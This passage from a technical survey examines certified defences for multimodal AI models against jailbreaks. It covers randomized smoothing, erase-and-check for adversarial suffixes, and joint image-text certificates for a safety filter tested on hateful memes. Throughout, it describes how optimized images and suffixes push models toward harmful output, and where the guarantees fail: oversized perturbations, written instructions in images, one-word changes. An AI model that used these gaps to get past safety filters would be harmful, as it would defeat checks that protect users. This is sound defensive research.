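The attacks were only partly adaptive. Rando and colleagues optimized them on the protected weights but kept the old goal of making the model begin its response with an agreeable phrase. Circuit breakers act on the model's activations, so a stronger attack would also be optimized to keep those activations close to their usual values. Rando and colleagues suggest combining the two goals in future attacks.

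The protected model refused about 65% of the requests that came with a separately optimized image, and many of its other replies were gibberish. Rando and colleagues did not count replies full of special characters as successful attacks, because the automatic judges sometimes mistook them for harmful answers. That is reasonable for measuring whether an attacker obtained dangerous information. But they didn't measure how the protected model handled harmless requests, and Chameleon already refused many of those before they added circuit breakers.

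## Certified robustness

The failed attacks on Q-MLLM and DiffCAP left open whether a stronger search would have succeeded. A certificate removes this doubt for a limited range of inputs by proving that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, alters the system's decision. The proof covers every attack within that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Some methods prove robustness by analyzing the network itself. In 2019, exact methods of this kind could handle only networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Randomized smoothing avoids this size limit by treating the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work on smoothing builds on.

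### A vote over noisy copies

Let $f$ be any image classifier. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture $x$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and runs $f$ on each copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The guarantee applies to $g$, not to $f$. SmoothLLM also takes a vote over altered copies of the input, but with Gaussian noise one can calculate how far an attacker can shift the vote.

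Suppose $f$ answers A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. If the change is small compared with the noise, the distributions of noisy copies before and after it overlap heavily, so the share of A cannot fall very far. The proof bounds this drop by assuming the worst classifier consistent with $p_A$.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies that classifier. Each possible noisy copy has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability after the attack divided by its probability before. The worst classifier answers A on the copies with the lowest ratios, because those become rarest after the attack, and it includes just enough of them to make up the share $p_A$ beforehand. With Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of $\delta$.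 The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and after the attack it answers A on a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If the system decides on A whenever the share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the decision is safe against every change shorter than the certified radius

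$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

A majority vote between two classes has $\tau = 0.5$, which makes the last term zero. Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p_A$ alone cannot certify a radius larger than $R$, because the worst-case classifier with that $p_A$ changes its answer just beyond $R$. A real network is rarely the worst case, so it usually withstands larger perturbations than its certificate guarantees.

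### What the radius covers

Suppose the noise has $\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99% of the noisy copies give the same answer. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so a majority vote has a radius of 1.16. If the system needs only a tenth of the copies to support the decision, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28 and the radius grows to 1.80. However, a filter that blocks a picture when a tenth of the copies look unsafe will block more harmless pictures than a majority vote would.

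Both radii are Euclidean lengths. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, some changes have these lengths:

| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| One colour value, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Every value, by 1 level out of 255 | 1.5 |
| A black dot of 2 by 2 pixels on a white background | 3.5 |
| Every value, by 16 levels | 24.3 |
| Black writing that covers 1% of a white page | 38.8 |

A change of 16/255 to every value, the smallest budget Qi and colleagues used for jailbreak images, is far outside both radii. The smaller radius doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by one level, which nobody would notice. But the images that made open multimodal models produce toxic phrases in 2023 differed from the originals by average lengths of only 0.9 to 3.9. If those lengths use the same pixel scale as the radii, certificates of this size would have covered some of the attacks.

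### Sampling and denoising

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so an evaluator runs the network on $n$ noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. Even if all $n$ copies give the same answer, the bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$. For a majority vote with $\sigma = 0.5$, this limits the radius to 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

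Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each photograph to compute its certified radius, which took 110 seconds. Classifying a photograph without computing its radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, which cannot reverse the vote but may bring it close enough to even that the system abstains most of the time.

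Noise at this level also ruins the accuracy of a classifier trained only on clean photographs. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy photographs, but retraining a large existing model this way is impractical. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still holds because $f$ can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

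Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Their method resembles DiffPure, which has no proof because it purifies a picture once and takes no vote. Carlini and colleagues removed the noise in a single step, which avoids the computation that each further step would add (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Using a single step also made the classifier more accurate, perhaps because each further step destroys some information about the original picture.

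The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the percentage of photographs that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one listed.

| Radius | Trained on noise: certified | Trained on noise: no attack | Denoiser: certified | Denoiser: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 71.1 | 82.8 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 54.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 29.5 | 60.0 |
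| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 13.1 | 60.0 |

Part of the improvement comes from a much better classifier, which reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs with no defense. The denoiser's advantage also disappears when the noise is heavy. At a radius of 3.0, the best earlier system certified 23.4%, using a classifier trained for the purpose.

### From classes to written answers

A vote needs a small set of possible decisions, but a vision-language model writes sentences. It may describe one noisy copy of an image as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a beach with a dog". If each wording counts as a separate class, no class gets many votes.

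Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this with an oracle, a second model that sorts the vision-language model's answers into classes. The oracle can label answers as harmful or harmless, match them to a fixed list of robot commands, or group answers that mean the same thing. The method adds noise to the image while keeping the typed prompt fixed, and the theorem applies to the vision-language model and the oracle together.

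The oracle makes mistakes, so the share of votes it reports, $q$, differs from the true share $p$. If it mislabels a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers in each of two classes, then

$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

With $q = 0.90$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the true share is 0.944. Mistakes of this sort pull the count toward an even split, so the reported majority is smaller than the real one. Seferis and colleagues conclude that $q$ is a safe lower bound on the true share even when $\epsilon$ is unknown, as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half.

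That conclusion requires the oracle to be equally unreliable on both classes. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful, and the oracle misses 40% of those but never mislabels a harmless one. Its overall error rate is only 24%, yet it labels 64% of the answers harmless, and the certificate then applies to the wrong verdict. In practice, the judge that Sansoterra and colleagues used was wrong about twice as often on unsafe responses as on safe ones. An evaluator could measure the two error rates separately and correct for them, but would need human labels.

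Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 on the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. Of the four requests shown in detail, one had no certificate for refusal because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy copies. With at most 10,000 copies, no radius could exceed 1.60, while Qi and colleagues' smallest budget allows changes of length 24.3. Noise may well disrupt those larger attacks too, but the proof doesn't cover them, although Seferis and colleagues describe the method as a provable defense against recent attacks.

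They also worked out how the average radius depends on the number of copies:

$$\frac{\bar{R}(n)}{\bar{R}(\infty)} \approx 1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At 99.9% confidence $z$ is 3.29, so 100 copies should give 46% of the largest possible average radius and 1,000 copies should give 83%. The formula assumes that the winning class usually gets at least 70% of the votes. In the experiment, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave, as predicted. The copies can run in parallel, so processing on four graphics processors took 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. A modest certificate therefore adds a tolerable delay, although the service still has to generate a hundred answers to each question.

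The certificate covers the majority verdict, not each individual answer. A verdict of "harmless" can be certified even if a third of the noisy copies lead to harmful answers, so the service has to return an answer that matches the verdict.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid the oracle by certifying the image encoder. They average the encoder's vectors over noisy copies of a picture and prove that the averaged vector for an attacked picture stays similar to the original vector for the clean one. With $\sigma = 0.5$, they could guarantee a cosine similarity above 0.5 for changes up to an average length of 0.455 for CLIP and 0.514 for SigLIP 2, another widely used encoder. These figures include a denoiser in front of the encoder and a small corrective network behind it. Without them, the averages were 0.101 and 0.134.

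A cosine similarity of 0.5 allows an angle of 60 degrees between the two vectors, and the proof doesn't establish what a language model would write when given such a vector. The certified vector is also the encoder's summary of the whole image. CLIPure cleaned this same summary vector, with almost no benefit to LLaVA.

Xia and colleagues also measured how conservative their proof is by attacking the protected encoder with full access to it. For CLIP, fewer than 1% of pictures had a certificate that reached a length of 0.75. Yet at a length of 2, the stronger of two attacks failed to push the similarity below 0.5 for 98% of pictures. At a length of 8, it failed for only 5.4%. The encoder was thus several times more robust than the proof guaranteed, but it lost most of that robustness well before a length of 24.3.

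### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to tokens, so certificates for text use other operations. The simplest is erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. A safety filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a request that the filter would flag, one of the versions checked is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens are.

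The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With up to 20 tokens erased, 97% and 98% of harmless prompts passed, respectively.

Checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the system has to try every combination of deletions, which takes about 167,000 runs for a prompt of 100 tokens with at most three additions. The method doesn't help against a perturbation that covers a whole picture, because erasing everything the attacker changed would erase the picture.

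*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies filters that vote over randomly altered text, such as text with some tokens replaced at random. The reasoning follows the Gaussian proof, except that many noisy texts share the same likelihood ratio. The worst-case filter answers "harmful" on a set of texts whose total probability is $p_A$ before the attack and as low as possible after it. Finding this set is a knapsack problem, like filling a container of fixed size with items at the lowest total price. The last group of texts with the same ratio may fit only in part. A filter that always answers yes or no can't flag half of a single text, which allows a slightly tighter bound.

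With random replacement, a filter based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens for changes anywhere in the prompt, and one based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 tokens for changes only at the end. Larger radii may be impossible because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a 20-token suffix can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A filter that classified the request the same way with and without the suffix would be wrong in one of the two cases.

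### Changing the picture and the text together

Separate certificates for a picture and its caption don't cover an attacker who changes both at once. In the simplest case, suppose a prompt contains two pictures, each with a certified radius of 1.16 as long as the other stays unchanged. If the attacker changes both by 1.0, the combined change has length 1.41, and neither certificate applies.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give a counterexample that mixes text and images. The noisy text can take one of two values. The attack makes value $b$ much more probable than before, while value $a$ stays about as probable. The image contributes one Gaussian number $z$, with $\sigma = 1$, which the attack shifts by $r$. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios and taking logarithms gives

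$$\log\gamma_{\text{text}} + r z - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The worst-case classifier outputs "unsafe" when this total is below a cutoff. If the attack raises the probability of $b$ from 0.1% to 1%, and $r$ is 1, the limit on $z$ is 2.3 lower for $b$ than for $a$. Because the limit on the image depends on the text, a proof that handles the two separately misses the true worst case.

The theorem treats each noisy picture and noisy text as a pair and ranks the pairs by the product of the two ratios. The worst-case classifier labels the lowest-ranked pairs "unsafe" until they make up the share $p_A$. The Gaussian noise breaks the ties that complicate the text-only problem, so a single cutoff always exists and can be found by repeatedly halving the search range. The calculation then takes the worst result over all allowed changes to the text. With random replacement, the result depends only on how many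 tokens change, so the calculation doesn't have to try every possible change. The theorem reduces to the Gaussian result when the text is fixed and to the knapsack bound when the picture is fixed.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LlavaGuard, a safety filter that reads pictures and text. They kept the 400 hateful memes in which the filter classified the picture and the words as safe separately but unsafe together. The averages below cover only the roughly 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate.

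| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image certificate only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text certificate only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius allows for one appended token. The share of examples with a certificate fell quickly as changes to both the image and the text grew. It was 36% to 38% with three appended tokens and an image change of length 0.5, and almost zero with five tokens. When the attacker could edit words anywhere, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. In one meme, replacing "love" with "hate" alone changed the verdict.

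The image radii look large compared with the earlier ones, mainly because the threshold is so low. The filter counts an example as unsafe if it would flag more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies, about one in 22,000. $\Phi^{-1}$ of that threshold is −3.91. The reported radii are possible only with the larger of the two noise levels tested, $\sigma = 1$, so the threshold contributes 3.91 to each radius. With a majority vote, the average image radius would be close to zero. In a small test, attacks within the certified limits raised the share of noisy copies that the filter judged safe to about 74%. The certificate still held, but the attacks would have succeeded against a majority vote.

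Such a low threshold is also hard to apply. If an attack leaves the unsafe share just above it, the filter needs about 100,000 noisy copies for a 99% chance of getting even one unsafe verdict. Certifying a picture with 10,000 copies took 156 seconds on a current data-centre processor, and a joint certificate took about 500 seconds. At the speed for pictures, 100,000 copies would take roughly 26 minutes. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless examples under this rule, although a filter that reacts to so few unsafe verdicts would probably have many false alarms.

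MMCert is a 2024 method for models that take several types of input. As Delattre and colleagues describe it, MMCert runs the model on many random samples of the text tokens and image patches, then takes a vote over the outputs. The certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a set number of tokens and patches, however much each one changes. This suits tasks in which the evidence is spread widely, since a small sample then usually contains enough of it. Memes are a poor fit because their meaning can depend on one word and one part of the picture.

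In Delattre and colleagues' comparison, an MMCert-style vote certified none of the 100 memes, even when it kept half of each input. But the filter still flagged an average of 12% of those samples as unsafe, far above the 0.0046% that the joint method required. At least some memes must have passed the joint method's threshold, so the comparison apparently used a stricter threshold for MMCert. It doesn't establish that MMCert would fail under the same rule.

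### What a proof does not cover

A certificate covers only perturbations up to a certain length, called its radius. A third party who has to keep an image looking normal may stay within the radius, but a malicious user can submit an image with a perturbation twenty times the radius.

Written instructions also fall outside the guarantee. Adding writing that covers 1% of a white page changes the picture by 38.8 (see the table of lengths), about ten times the largest average radius here. If the writing is already in the picture when the system computes a certificate, the certificate protects the decision the model made after reading it.

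The same problem affects optimized perturbations, because the operator sees only the picture received, not the clean original. A certificate for that picture shows that any original within the radius would have led to the same decision. If the attacker's change was larger than the radius, the certified decision may be wrong. A model that complies with a harmful request whatever the picture shows can also be certified for a large radius, because changing the picture doesn't change its decision.

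The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. An agent that works through twenty screenshots makes at least twenty decisions, and each needs its own certificate. In their survey of attacks, Jain and colleagues conclude that certificates suit single components that process images or sound, and that certifying a whole multimodal system remains difficult.

A more basic objection is that Euclidean distance does not reliably measure how much a change to a picture matters. Adding a black decimal point of 2 by 2 pixels to a white price tag can turn 24998 into 249.98. This change has a length of 3.5, which is inside the average joint radius of 3.76. If a model's reading of the price were certified at that radius, the model would have to read both tags the same way, so it would provably misread one of them. Brightening every pixel by three levels changes nothing that matters, but it has a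 length of 4.6 and falls outside the radius.

This limit matters more for some decisions than for others. Whether a photograph shows a weapon rarely depends on four pixels, so a filter for violent pictures can reasonably have a radius of 3 or 4. The correct reading of a receipt, medicine label or road sign can depend on very small marks, so a developer who wants accurate answers there has to accept a smaller radius. The same limit applies to text, as in the meme where one word reversed the verdict.

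### Certificates for sound

The smoothing theorem doesn't depend on what the input numbers represent. Seferis and colleagues add Gaussian noise to pictures and use an oracle to classify the model's replies. Doing the same with waveforms would therefore give an audio-language model a valid certificate for its majority verdict. The certificate's usefulness would depend on how much noise the model tolerates.

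The certified radius is harder to interpret for audio. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) notes that a certificate applies to the space in which the system adds the noise. Adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee about changes to the recording, while adding it to a spectrogram or other features gives a guarantee about changes to those features. A small change to the recording may move the features further than the certificate allows. The paper recommends that researchers report where they add the noise, how they adjust the volume and how the radius compares with the signal's strength.

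Volume matters because the same perturbation is stronger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one. Length also matters because the same radius allows a smaller change per value in a longer recording. Fifteen seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second contain 240,000 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 0.24% of full scale in every value. Over ten minutes, the same radius covers a change of only 0.04%.

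*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) smooths the latent vectors that represent sound inside models that can listen and speak at the same time. It draws on earlier certified methods for images and structured outputs. Any certificate for this smoothing would apply to changes in the latent vectors. To cover an attacker who supplies a recording, the certificate would also need a proven limit on how much a change in the waveform can change those vectors.
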